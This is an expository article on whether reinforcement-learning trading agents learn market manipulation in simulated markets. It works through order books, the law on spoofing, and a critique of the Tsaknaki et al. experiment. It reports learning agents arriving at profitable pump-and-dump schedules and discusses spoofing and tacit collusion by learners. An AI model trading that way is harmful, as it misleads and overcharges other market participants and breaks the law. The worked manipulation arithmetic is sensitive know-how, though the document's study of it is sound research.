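# Learned market manipulation in simulated order-book markets with several learning agents

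## Order books, price impact, manipulation and learning agents

Market manipulation means moving a price, or giving other traders a false picture of supply and demand, in order to profit from the result. People usually plan it, but a trading program that adjusts its own strategy to increase profit may learn to manipulate without any plan, because doing so was profitable during training. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, warn that such programs may strain rules that regulators designed around human intent and accountability.

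Researchers study the problem in simulated markets, where programs trade with one another on an artificial exchange. Real data are poorly suited to this work because manipulation typically consists of a sequence of orders that look harmless individually. Public order records don't name traders, so, as Byrd (2022) notes in *Learning Not to Spoof*, nobody can use them to link two orders to the same trader. A simulation records who sent each order, and it lets a researcher change one market rule and retrain the program from scratch.

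### A small order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, according to the survey *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book is the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders. A trader who sends a limit order names a quantity and the worst acceptable price. If nobody on the other side will trade at that price, the order joins the list, and its owner can cancel it at any time. A market order trades at once at the best prices on the list. Gould and colleagues stress that the two names only mark whether an incoming order trades on arrival, so a limit order to buy at a price above the cheapest offer behaves as a market order.

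The table shows an invented order book, with prices in dollars and quantities in shares. The last two columns are alternatives that start from the same book.

| Price | Side | At the start | After a market order to buy 700 | After a limit order to buy 2,700 at 10.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.05 | sell | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 10.03 | sell | 400 | – | 400 |
| 10.02 | sell | 300 | – | 300 |
| 10.00 | buy | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
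| 9.99 | buy | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Midprice | | 10.01 | 10.025 | 10.01 |
| Spread | | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Order imbalance | | 0 | −0.33 | 0.82 |

At the start, the best bid, the highest price anyone offers to pay, is 10.00. The best ask, the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, is 10.02. The spread is the gap between them, and the midprice is the price halfway between them. Depth is the volume waiting at a given price, here 300 shares at each of the best prices.

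Suppose a trader now sends a market order to buy 700 shares. It buys all 300 shares offered at 10.02 dollars and then all 400 at 10.03, for a total of 7,018 dollars, or about 10.026 a share. The lowest remaining offer is 10.05, so the midprice has risen by 1.5 cents.

Go back to the start and suppose instead that a trader places a limit order to buy 2,700 shares at 10.00. Nobody sells at that price, so nothing trades, and bid, ask and midprice stay where they were. Only the order imbalance changes, that is, the difference between the volume waiting to buy and the volume waiting to sell near the best prices. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, measure it at the best prices alone and divide by the total:

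$$I = \frac{n^b - n^a}{n^b + n^a}$$

where $n^b$ is the volume waiting at the best bid and $n^a$ the volume waiting at the best ask. The measure runs from −1 to 1. In the example it jumps from 0 to 2,700/3,300, or about 0.82.

Gould and Bonart found that the imbalance helped predict the direction of the next midprice move for all ten of the heavily traded Nasdaq stocks they studied throughout 2014. Forecasts that used it were about 50–60% better than forecasts that ignored the book for stocks whose minimum price step is large relative to their price, and 10–30% better for the others. Other traders therefore have good reason to treat a long queue of buyers as evidence that the price will rise, so a false queue can benefit the person who creates it.

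Most exchanges give orders priority by price and then by time of arrival, so in the example the 2,700 new shares trade after the 300 that were already there. Some futures markets instead divide an incoming order among all the orders at the best price in proportion to their size. Gould and colleagues observe that traders in such a market may gain by posting more than they want to trade. The proportional rule can therefore give traders a reason to overstate their interest even when they don't intend to deceive anyone.

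### Why trading moves prices

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so it is not obvious why a trade should move the price in either direction. *Order flow and price formation* (Lillo, 2021) gives three explanations. Trades may reveal private information, which leads other people to revise their estimates of the asset's value. Traders may correctly forecast short-term price movements that would have happened without them. Or supply and demand may fluctuate for reasons unrelated to information and move the price mechanically. These explanations have different implications for manipulation. A purchase with no forecast behind it should have little lasting effect if buyers merely forecast well, but a trader with no private information can still mislead other people if they treat purchases as evidence of it.

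Price impact is the change in price that a trade or an order causes. It is temporary if it fades and permanent if it lasts. Suppose that after the purchase of 700 shares, new sellers arrive at 10.03 and the midprice falls back from 10.025 to 10.015. One cent of the rise was temporary, and the remaining half cent is permanent if it lasts. In the model that Tsaknaki and colleagues use, temporary impact affects only the execution price of the trader's own order, while permanent impact shifts the market price from which all later trades start. This split is a simplification, since Lillo reports that in many empirical studies the effect of a trade declines slowly, which puts real impact somewhere between the two.

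Whether a trader can profit from price impact depends on how long the impact lasts. Suppose the buyer of the 700 shares sells them immediately, before anyone has reacted. The book holds bids for 300 shares at 10.00 and 500 at 9.99, so the sale brings in 6,996 dollars. This round trip, a sequence of trades that begins and ends with no holding, loses 22 dollars. To make a profit, the trader needs to sell at an average price above 10.026. That requires either that the earlier purchases keep the price up by themselves or that other traders buy in response to the rise.

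### How a program learns to trade

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns through trial and error which actions lead to better results. At each step, the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, which might include whether it holds shares and how long the queues are. It then takes an action, such as buying, placing a limit order, cancelling or waiting, and receives a number called the reward, which in trading is usually profit. The policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise total reward over time. A learner is an agent whose trading rule changes in this way or through another search for higher reward. The background traders are the other simulated participants, whose rules the researcher fixes in advance.

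Byrd describes Q-learning as probably the most common of the methods that need no model of the environment. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the state that followed. $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, discounts later rewards. The bracketed term is what the step turned out to be worth minus the earlier estimate. Suppose the earlier estimate was 5, the reward was 3, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 10. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the step was worth $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$, so the estimate rises by $0.1 \times (12 - 5) = 0.7$ to 5.7.

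The discounted term lets an agent learn sequences of actions. An action that loses money, such as buying at ever higher prices, gets a high estimate if it leads to a state in which selling earns back more than the loss. The formula does not distinguish between a gain from a good forecast and a gain from misleading someone. When the amounts to trade can take any value, neural networks replace the table of estimates. Tsaknaki and colleagues use a method of this type, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient.

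A program that always took the action with the highest estimate would never learn how good the others are, so part of its behaviour during training has to be random, which is called exploration. Byrd tries two versions. One takes a random action in a set proportion of steps, and the other draws every action at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimates. Exploration matters when interpreting a negative result, because a learner that did not manipulate may have had no profitable manipulation to find, or may never have tried the whole sequence of actions.

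All of this assumes that the same action in the same state leads, on average, to the same outcome. Background traders with fixed rules can satisfy that condition, provided the state records enough of the market. A second learner breaks it, because the first learner's rewards and next states then depend on a policy that is changing. Take two market makers, traders who continuously quote a price to buy and a price to sell and earn the gap. The first learns that a spread of four cents earns well while the second quotes five. The second then learns to quote three, which makes the first one's estimates out of date. When the first adapts, the market changes for the second. Their policies may stabilize or keep changing indefinitely, and where they settle can depend on chance events early in training. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes a fixed environment, so it does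 not cover this case.

### Manipulation by trades, by orders and through a reference price

In trade-based manipulation, a trader moves a price through real purchases or sales in order to profit from the change. The best-known pattern is the pump and dump, in which the trader buys until the price has risen and then sells. Every order executes, and other traders are misled only by what they infer from the trades. Some models of price impact allow a trader to profit even if nobody is misled. They permit dynamic arbitrage, a round trip whose positive expected profit comes only from the trader's own effect on prices.

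Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. In the example, the bid for 2,700 shares raised the imbalance to 0.82. If other traders mistake that queue for real demand and raise their own bids, a trader who already owns shares can sell to them at the higher price and cancel the large bid. This is profitable only if other traders react to the order book. If they ignore it, the spoofer gains nothing and still risks having to buy the shares.

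A trader can also move a reference price, which is a price that another contract uses to determine a payment. The round trip above lost 22 dollars. Suppose the same trader also holds a contract that pays according to the midprice of 10,000 shares, and the exchange records the midprice just after the purchase, at 10.025 instead of 10.01. The contract gains 150 dollars, which more than covers the loss on the shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and swaps, covers this form of manipulation in its guidance on trading in the closing period, when an exchange determines the settlement price. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) extends the idea to the windows in which price-reporting agencies collect transactions for an index. It also gives the example of a trader who builds up a large position just before the close with the intent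 to disrupt it. A learner has an incentive to find this form of manipulation only if its reward includes the profit from the second contract as well as from the shares.

The forms can overlap. A trader may send false signals during the closing period with bids they never mean to fill, and the CFTC treats such bids as a possible breach of both the closing-period rule and the ban on spoofing.

### The law on spoofing and the problem of intent

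The *Prohibited transactions* section of the U.S. Code forbids spoofing and similar conduct. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". Congress added the ban in 2010, which made spoofing a crime, as the court noted in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). The section applies to venues for futures and swaps, but researchers who simulate a stock market, such as Byrd, borrow its definition.

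Whether cancelling an order is illegal depends on the trader's intent. The CFTC reads the statute as requiring intent "beyond recklessness", so careless or accidental trading does not qualify, though recklessness is enough to break the closing-period rule. A trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to trade commits no offence. A single instance can break the law, and a partial fill does not automatically clear the trader. The regulator does not have to show that the trader intended to manipulate the market. Several commenters asked for that requirement, but the CFTC declined because the statute mentions only an intent to cancel.

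The law needs this mental element because cancelling orders is so ordinary. Bonart and Gould (2015), in *Latency and Liquidity Provision in a Limit Order Book*, counted events at the best prices of five heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over six months. Cancellations made up 44–46% of them and market orders 2–3%. The figure is higher as a share of limit orders rather than events. In the four weeks of data that *Fill Probabilities in a Limit Order Book with State-Dependent Stochastic Order Flows* (2024) examines, traders cancelled about 99.9% of limit orders. Traders have many innocent reasons to cancel, such as when they fear that a better-informed person is about to trade against them or when waiting has become too costly. A simulation that flags every cancelled order as suspicious would therefore flag nearly every limit order.

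A learning agent has no state of mind to examine. Its table holds one estimate for placing a bid in one state and another for cancelling in a later state, connected only by the training that raised both. Byrd argues that a human could hardly spoof inadvertently but a learning agent plausibly could, and that such spoofing may not be a violation under the CFTC's guidance. This is one researcher's interpretation, not a court ruling, and it does not consider the people responsible for the agent. The statute applies to persons, and a developer who deploys a policy after watching it place and cancel thousands of bids knows that it will cancel more. It is much less clear whether that knowledge amounts to the intent the statute requires.

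In a simulation, researchers can use a policy's behaviour as a proxy for intent. They can measure how often the policy cancels its orders, and run it again with those orders hidden from the other traders. If the profit disappears when the orders are hidden, the policy was making money from other traders' reactions to them. This identifies the conduct that the law is aimed at, but does not prove a legal offence.

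### Tacit collusion is a different thing

Several learning agents in one market can also sustain profits above the competitive level without manipulation, agreement or communication. This is called tacit collusion, and unlike spoofing, it requires more than one agent. Suppose two market makers could each cover their costs with a spread of one cent, yet both quote four and neither undercuts the other. Their customers pay an extra cent and a half per share on each trade. But every quote is genuine and open to anyone, and the midprice may be exactly right.

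Manipulation and collusion require different evidence. To show manipulation, a study has to show that a trade or an order moved a price or misled someone, and that the profit came from that effect. To show collusion, it needs a competitive benchmark, and preferably a test of what happens when one agent undercuts the others. As Aldridge (2026) recalls in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, even a fully competitive dealer charges a spread to make up for losses to better-informed customers, so the benchmark spread is above zero. A wide spread quoted by two learners may therefore be competitive, collusive, or a sign that neither explored narrower quotes for long enough. Manipulation and collusion can also occur together, for instance if several learners push a price the same way and each profits only as long as all of them keep doing so.

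### The question for a simulated market

Aldridge also recounts an experiment by Gode and Sunder in which traders who bid at random but could not accept a loss came close to the efficiency of human traders, while random traders without that constraint did not. Aldridge concludes that the structure of a market matters more than the sophistication of its traders, and it is reasonable to suspect the same of misconduct. A learner starts with no inclination to manipulate, and what it learns to do depends on what was profitable in the market where it trained.

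Simulated markets differ widely in which behavior they can make profitable. Some have no order book, only a formula that turns trades into prices, so spoofing is impossible. Others have a book but fill it with what Gould and Bonart call zero-intelligence order flow (in the simplest case, orders and cancellations that arrive at random at fixed rates), so a false bid cannot mislead anyone. The available profits change again if the market adds traders who read the queues, a second learner, or a contract that settles on the price. A study of any simulated market therefore has to establish which features create or remove the profit from manipulation.

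## The starting point: one learner facing a price formula

The simplest market in which a program could learn to manipulate prices has one trader and uses a formula instead of an order book to set a new price after each trade. Because there is nobody to mislead, the trader can manipulate the price only through real purchases and sales. Whether this is profitable depends on the shape of the formula, so a researcher can work it out mathematically before training the program.

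### When a round trip makes money

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out which price formulas permit dynamic arbitrage by a trader with no private information about the asset. They call this arbitrage price manipulation.

Suppose a trade of $v$ shares moves the price permanently by $\sqrt{v}$ cents, and every trade executes halfway between the price before it and the price after it. The price starts at 10.00 dollars. A trader buys one share in each of four steps, and each purchase raises the price by one cent. The shares cost 10.005, 10.015, 10.025 and 10.035, or 40.08 dollars in all. The trader then sells all four at once. This sale lowers the price by only two cents, from 10.04 to 10.02, so it brings in 10.03 a share, or 40.12 dollars. The trader made four cents, and the price ended two cents above where it began.

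If impact had been proportional to volume, at one cent a share, the sale would have pushed the price back to 10.00. The trader would have received 10.02 a share and broken even. The trader profits because four small purchases move the price further than one sale of the same total size.

The profit also grows quickly with volume. Forty purchases of one share followed by ten sales of four shares earn four dollars, a hundred times as much for ten times the volume. Huberman and Stanzl show that the expected profit rises with the square of the number of steps, while its standard deviation rises more slowly. With enough steps, the trader can make the expected profit as large, and the risk per dollar of expected profit as small, as desired. They call this quasi-arbitrage and prove that, if price impact follows the same rule at all times, only permanent impact proportional to volume rules it out.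 If permanent impact grew more than proportionally, the trader would instead buy in large pieces and sell in small ones. Temporary impact can take a more general form without allowing quasi-arbitrage.

A simulated market can be open to manipulation even when price impact is proportional. In one case from the same paper, each share moves the price by one dollar in the first two steps and not at all in the third, so a trader who buys one share at 11 and another at 12 can sell both at 12. More generally, a market that becomes much easier to trade in over time allows manipulation. The execution price matters too. Huberman and Stanzl's sufficient condition is that a trade's own price includes at least half of its permanent impact, as in the example above. A simulator that fills a purchase at the old price and moves the price only afterwards gives the trader a small advantage on every trade, which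 a learner can exploit.

### Whether real impact has this shape

*Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (Guéant, 2013) restates the theorem in the form Jim Gatheral published in 2010 and explains why it was inconvenient. Practitioners mostly used models that split impact into a permanent and a temporary part, following Almgren and Chriss. The theorem requires the permanent part to be proportional to volume, but measurements show that impact is concave, meaning it grows less than proportionally. Lillo reviews many studies in which the price change over a large order, executed in pieces, is roughly proportional to the square root of the order's size.

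Guéant addresses this by making the impact of each share depend on how much the trader has already traded, so that later shares move the price less than the first ones. Apart from random news, the price depends only on how far the trader's holding is from its starting point, so selling takes the price back down the same curve that buying took it up. Total impact is concave, yet no round trip has a positive expected profit. In the square-root example, each trade instead starts again on the steep part of the curve.

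More recent papers also support the finding that impact fades over time. *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* (2025) notes that prices partly revert after a large order ends, which fits models of fading impact but not models of fixed permanent impact. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo Stock Exchange data to show that the impact of a single order is concave in its volume and then fades.

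When impact fades over time, whether manipulation is possible still depends on the price formula. *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (2026) examines impact that is a power of the trading speed and fades as a power of time, and finds that manipulation is ruled out only when impact is proportional to speed. In some of the profitable round trips it constructs, the trader alternates quickly between buying and selling, so the holding barely changes while the price drifts. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), however, produces concave impact without any profitable round trip, at least when costs are measured in the logarithm of the price. A modeller therefore cannot tell from a concave curve in real data whether manipulation is possible in that market, because two formulas can match the curve equally well even if a learner could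 profit from manipulation under only one of them.

### The market that Tsaknaki and colleagues built

Tsaknaki and colleagues deliberately chose a formula that permits manipulation, and asked whether a learner would find it. The market price $S_t$ and the price $\tilde S_t$ at which the trader deals are

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma \xi_t, \qquad \tilde S_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$$

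Here $v_t$ is the number of shares bought at step $t$, negative for a sale, and $\xi_t$ is random noise with mean zero and variance one. The coefficient $\theta = 0.0001$ sets the permanent price impact, and $\kappa = 0.0003$ sets the temporary price impact. The trader can buy or sell at most 15 shares in each of the 21 steps and must end with a holding of zero.

The exponent $\delta$ is 0.1, which makes the impact function far more concave than a square root. Ten times the volume raises the permanent impact by only 26%, and buying a thousandth of a share moves the price half as far as buying a whole share. This choice makes manipulation easy to find. With $\delta = 1$ and the other parameters unchanged, the expected cash from any round trip would be $(\theta/2 - \kappa)\sum v_t^2$, or $-0.00025\sum v_t^2$. This is negative for every schedule, so the profit comes entirely from the concavity.

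The learner's inputs are its holding, the step number and the price. Its training method, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, trains two neural networks together, an actor that chooses each trade and a critic that estimates the trade's total future reward. Training adjusts the actor to favour trades with higher estimates, and random noise added to its choices makes the learner explore different trades. Training lasted 500 episodes of 21 steps each.

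The rival method is given the form of the price equation but not its parameters. It estimates $\theta$, $\delta$ and $\kappa$ by regression on 500 or 5,000 simulated executions in which a trader buys at constant speed. A numerical optimiser then uses the estimates to search for the most profitable round trip. Tsaknaki and colleagues added two benchmarks that use the true parameters. One is the same optimiser, and the other is the best schedule with a single buying speed and a single selling speed, which they call pump and dump.

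### The profit from two trading speeds

The second benchmark is simple enough to calculate by hand. The trader buys $\alpha$ shares in each of the first $n$ steps, then sells the total in equal parts over the remaining $m$. The noise averages out, and the expected cash is

$$E[X] = A\,\alpha^{1+\delta} - B\,\alpha^2$$

$$A = \frac{\theta n}{2}\left[n + 1 - (m-1)\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{\delta}\right], \qquad B = \frac{\kappa\,n\,(n+m)}{m}$$

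The first term is the gain from permanent impact and the second is the temporary cost. Since the gain grows with $\alpha^{1.1}$ and the cost with $\alpha^2$, the gain is larger whenever $A$ is positive and the trades are small enough. A higher $\kappa$ shrinks the profit without ever removing it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best speed:

$$\alpha^* = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)A}{2B}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\delta}}$$

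When the trader buys for 18 steps and sells for 3, $A$ is 0.01495 and $B$ is 0.0378. The best buying speed is 0.1836 shares a step, so the trader accumulates 3.3 shares and sells 1.1 in each of the last three steps. The expected cash is 0.00104. No other split does better, although buying for 17 steps comes within a quarter of a percent.

If the trader buys for 20 steps and sells everything in the last one, $A$ rises to 0.021, but $B$ more than triples, to 0.126, because the single large sale has a high temporary cost. The best speed falls to 0.0703, and the expected cash falls by about half, to 0.00051. The learner settled on a schedule with this same shape.

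### What the learner earned

In the first training episodes, the learner bought and sold with no clear pattern. By the end, its trades were smaller, and it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold at the last, as required by the rule that its holding must end at zero. Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested every strategy in 1,000 new simulations at each of three volatilities. The table gives the mean final cash in units of 0.0001. For the two estimated strategies, they repeated the estimation 100 times, and the percentage is the share of repetitions in which a test rejected, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that expected cash is zero. The other rows give the p-value of a single test.

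| Strategy | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, true parameters | 13 (p = 0.01) | 14 (p = 0.07) | 32 (p = 0.48) |
| Optimiser, true parameters | 23 (p = 0.02) | 25 (p = 0.11) | 48 (p = 0.58) |
| Optimiser, 500 executions | −1,071 (54%) | −2,562 (34%) | −5,942 (46%) |
| Optimiser, 5,000 executions | 13 (36%) | 1 (5%) | −4,082 (33%) |
| Learner, 500 episodes | 5 (p = 0.001) | 5 (p = 0.01) | 11 (p = 0.40) |

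The learner made a statistically significant profit at the low and middle volatilities, and no strategy did at the high one. The learner's mean profit of 0.0005 is almost exactly what the 20-and-1 schedule should earn. At the middle volatility, only the learner passes the usual 5% test. Tsaknaki and colleagues also count the optimiser with 5,000 executions as significantly profitable there, but its mean profit is 0.0001, and a 5% test gives a significant result in about 5% of cases even when the true profit is zero.

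The learner passed that test by trading little. At the middle volatility, the two benchmarks with true parameters earned about three and five times as much on average, but their results varied far more. The standard deviation of the learner's cash was 0.0077, while that of the best 20-and-1 schedule would be about 0.0113. This suggests the learner bought roughly 0.05 shares a step instead of the schedule's 0.07. Smaller trades lower the standard deviation in proportion but lower the profit by less, so the profit is easier to distinguish from zero.

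The estimated strategies failed because the regressions were poor. At the middle volatility, the estimate of the exponent $\delta$ was 0.79 from 500 executions and 0.48 from 5,000, against a true value of 0.1. Too high an exponent makes the optimiser trade cautiously, which explains missing profits but not large losses, which probably come from errors in the temporary impact. At the highest volatility with 500 executions, the standard error of $\kappa$ was more than five times the true value of $\kappa$. If the estimated cost of trading is close to zero, the optimiser will trade near the limit of 15 shares, and one such step costs 0.0675, about 65 times the profit of the best two-speed schedule.

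The comparison therefore slightly favors the learner. The rival treats its estimates as exact, and a version that traded less when they were uncertain would probably avoid the worst losses. The rival's results also average over 100 data sets, including unlucky ones, while the learner's appear to rest on a single trained policy at each volatility. Repeating the training 100 times would show how often the learner fails.

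### How volatility limits exploitation

Volatility changes the spread of a fixed schedule's profit but not its expected value, because the noise has mean zero. The standard deviation of the profit is $\sigma$ times the square root of the sum of the squared holdings, which for the 18-and-3 schedule is about $8.8\sigma$. That gives 0.018, 0.026 and 0.148 at the three levels, close to what the simulations produced. For a single round trip, the standard deviation is 25 times the expected profit at the middle level and about 140 times at the high level.

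An average profit two standard errors above zero would require about 1,100 round trips at low volatility, 2,600 at medium volatility and 80,000 at high volatility. The tests used 1,000. The benchmarks with true parameters therefore show no significant profit at high volatility because there were too few tests, although the manipulation is still present. Noise harms the learner and the estimated strategies further because it also corrupts the data they learn from.

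The high volatility setting may be too high. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived 0.0168 from Microsoft's daily volatility, scaled to an execution lasting 0.39 of a day. This is the volatility of the whole execution, but the price equation applies it at each of the 21 steps, so the total comes to about 0.077. A step volatility of roughly 0.0037 would give the intended total of 0.0168. That step volatility is much closer to the middle setting, where the learner made money, than to the high one, where it did not. The paper's calibration therefore gives little reason to expect that noise would protect a market of this kind.

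### Did the learner discover manipulation?

The profits are real within the model, since the tests measure cash. It is less clear how the learner arrived at its schedule, because the reward may have pushed it there without any learning about price impact. The paper gives the reward for each step as

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

A purchase has a positive $v_t$, so the first term credits the learner with money it would pay. The true cash flow has the opposite sign, $-S_{t-1}v_t - \kappa v_t^2$. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that an agent maximising this reward one step at a time would always buy. In an appendix, they train the learner with the sign of the price term reversed. This reward matches the cash flow, except that it uses the price after the trade instead of before it. With this change, the learner sells in the first 20 steps and buys back at the end.

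The reversed schedule is no less manipulative, because the formula treats purchases and sales alike, so pushing the price down and buying back earns as much as the original schedule. But the reversal shows that the reward determined the direction, and the reward may also have produced the steady one-way trading. Either version immediately rewards the learner for trading in one direction, whether or not trades have a lasting effect on the price.

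The closing trade only partly offsets this. It reverses the whole holding and carries the opposite reward, but that reward is discounted. The learner's discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 20 steps later counts for $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, of its value. With a price of 1, trading one share at the first step and reversing it at the last yields a net discounted reward of 0.18, even if the price never moves. The manipulation the experiment is designed to detect is worth 0.0005. Unless the simulated price starts very close to zero, the incentive to trade early in one direction is hundreds of times stronger than the incentive to exploit price impact. The paper's parameter table does not list a starting price.

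The sale at the last step is also weak evidence, because the rules force it. A learner that had learned the trade-off between permanent and temporary impact would have started selling earlier, since spreading the sale over three steps doubles the expected profit, but this one sold only at the end. It may have stopped at a second-best solution, which is common with this type of training, but one would also expect this schedule from a learner that is rewarded for buying and then forced by the environment to sell.

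The reward does not explain the size of the trades. The printed reward for a single step is highest when the agent buys $S_t/2\kappa$ shares, about 1,667 at a price of 1, so an agent that maximised it step by step would always buy the maximum of 15. The tested learner seems to have bought about 0.05. This matters for the result because buying at a constant speed for 20 steps is profitable only below about 0.137 shares a step. The shrinking trades are the best sign that the learner learned something about its costs, though it is hard to see how it did so from the reward as printed.

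A control experiment with $\delta = 1$ and everything else unchanged could separate the explanations, because no round trip is profitable in that market. If a learner trained there still bought for 20 steps and sold at the last, the pattern would come from the reward and the closing rule. If it stopped trading, the evidence that the original learner had discovered the weakness in the price formula would be much stronger. A second control would use the actual cash flow as the reward, without discounting. Tsaknaki and colleagues report neither control. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can end in a profitable manipulative schedule, which is enough to worry someone about to deploy such a program, but it doesn't show that the learner found the schedule by detecting that weakness.

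### What the formula leaves out

Spoofing is impossible in this market because there is no order book, so the absence of spoofing here is not evidence about whether the learner would spoof if it could. The market also has no bid–ask spread. The best two-speed schedule earns about 0.0003 per share bought, so a spread wider than that would turn it into a loss. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) proves that ruling out dynamic arbitrage still requires proportional permanent impact when trades in one asset move the price of another. This market has only one asset, however, so the learner has no second position that could gain from a moved price.

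The formula's most important omission is the response of other traders. It returns the same impact however often the learner repeats its 20 purchases, while real traders might recognise the pattern and sell into it. Lillo reports that models with a one-way link from trades to prices miss a measurable effect in real data: a falling price attracts buyers and a rising one attracts sellers. Such traders would work against a pump, while those who follow the trend would help it. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) places one learner among simulated retail traders who herd, and the learner profits from their predictability. In that market a purchase can be profitable because it provokes other purchases, which a fixed price formula cannot represent.

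## Choosing an order-book simulator

In a market with an order book, the learner can post orders that never trade, and these matter only if something later in the simulation depends on them. The choice of simulator therefore depends on what happens after the learner acts. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, distinguish direct impact, the volume that an order removes from the book, from indirect impact, which arises when other participants adjust their behaviour. Any simulator that matches orders reproduces direct impact. Indirect impact depends on whether the later orders come from a recording, random draws at fixed rates, traders who follow written rules, or a model trained on real order data.

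### Replaying recorded orders

A replay simulator feeds the messages of a real trading day into an artificial exchange and lets the learner add its own. Frey, Sapora and colleagues (2023) built *JAX-LOB*, the first such simulator to run on a graphics processor (GPU). With 1,000 books running in parallel, it takes about 2.6 microseconds per message. It trained a learner at 550 steps a second, compared with 74 for their conventional version. One learner trades one stock, and the parallel books are separate episodes, not linked assets.

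In the order book from the first section, a purchase of 700 shares raised the best offer from 10.02 to 10.05. If somebody offered 200 shares at 10.02 a moment later on the real day, the replay repeats that offer, and the best offer falls back to 10.02 whatever the learner has done. A false bid has even less effect, because no recorded trader can raise a bid in response. Finding no spoofing in pure replay is therefore weak evidence that the learner wouldn't spoof in a market where other traders respond.

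Trade-based manipulation can still appear profitable because of a simulator fault. Suppose the learner offers its 700 shares at 10.04 before any recorded seller returns. JAX-LOB puts no price limit on market orders, so a recorded buyer who paid 10.02 for 300 shares on the real day would now pay 10.04, whereas a real buyer could have seen the higher price and waited. The learner gains about $4.29 on those shares.

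Replay uses recorded orders from real people, some of them better informed than the learner, whereas traders invented by a researcher may be too easy to profit from. For this reason, Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, used replay to train market makers on 417 markets of the prediction exchange Polymarket. This is a good reason to use replay when the learner's orders are too small to change other traders' behaviour, but not when studying manipulation, which works by changing that behaviour.

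### Several learners in a replayed market

*JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends JAX-LOB so that several agents learn at the same time, each with its own neural network. At each step, the program converts the agents' choices into orders, shuffles them and places them ahead of the next batch of recorded messages. In tests with random actions, two agent roles and 100 recorded messages a step, it ran about 22,000 steps a second on one GPU with one agent per role. With ten agents per role, it ran about 10,700 steps a second, compared with 30 for a CPU version. Training ten agents per role was 200 to 240 times faster than on the CPU version. This speed lets a researcher repeat the training with many random seeds instead of relying on a single trained policy.

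The learners can respond to one another, so a false order might mislead another learner that observes the book, but the recorded traders still ignore it. In a demonstration on orders for Amazon stock from 2024, a market maker learned alongside an agent that had to buy or sell 600 shares. The market maker mostly learned not to quote. When it did act, it placed one order deep in the book and another inside the spread on the opposite side.

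The deep order was probably the market maker's nearest available substitute for quoting on one side only, which its actions did not allow. The pattern resembles spoofing on a chart, but each order was for only 10 shares, the recorded traders could not react, and the market maker lost about 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest price step).

The agent with shares to trade did worse against the trained market maker than against a standard one. Mohl and colleagues take this as support for using several learners to model indirect impact, though they leave a closer study to future work. The result could also arise because a market maker that rarely quotes leaves fewer orders to trade with.

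### Orders that arrive at random

In the simplest market that Cheridito and Weiss simulate, market orders, limit orders and cancellations all arrive at random, so a false bid cannot mislead anyone. An order that the learner intends to cancel can still affect the price, for two mechanical reasons.

The learner's bids can affect prices in two ways. First, each new limit order to sell arrives a random number of ticks above the best bid. If the spread is two ticks and the learner posts a bid one tick higher, later sell orders also arrive one tick higher, although nothing has traded. Second, the price cannot fall past a long queue of bids until sellers have used it up. An order hidden from other traders, as in the spoofing test in the first section, still has this second effect if it can trade.

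Real trades have lasting effects in this market too, since the midprice recovered only slightly after a large market order. As with the price formulas, whether a round trip can exploit this depends on how impact grows with volume. A researcher can test this by running fixed schedules of purchases and sales before training a learner.

More elaborate random markets have the same weakness. Zimmer and Costa (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control*, trained one market maker in a simulated market for one asset, where orders arrive in clusters and the spread and price trend vary over time. The prices of new orders follow the midprice, which the learner's own quotes can move. A learner might therefore shift the market with quotes alone, even though no simulated trader reads them.

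### Adding traders who react

Cheridito and Weiss then added traders who buy more when the queue of buyers is longer and sell more when the queue of sellers is longer. They placed a limit order to sell 60 lots at the best ask and averaged the price path over 10,000 simulations. The order was large, since only about 100 lots traded in the whole 150 seconds. It lowered the price much more with the reacting traders than without them, because they responded to the longer queue of sellers by selling more.

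After a market order, the same traders had the opposite effect, and the price recovered more strongly than in the purely random market. This one change to the population therefore increased the influence of resting orders on the price and reduced that of executed trades. The choice of background traders in a simulator can thus make spoofing more attractive and a pump and dump less attractive.

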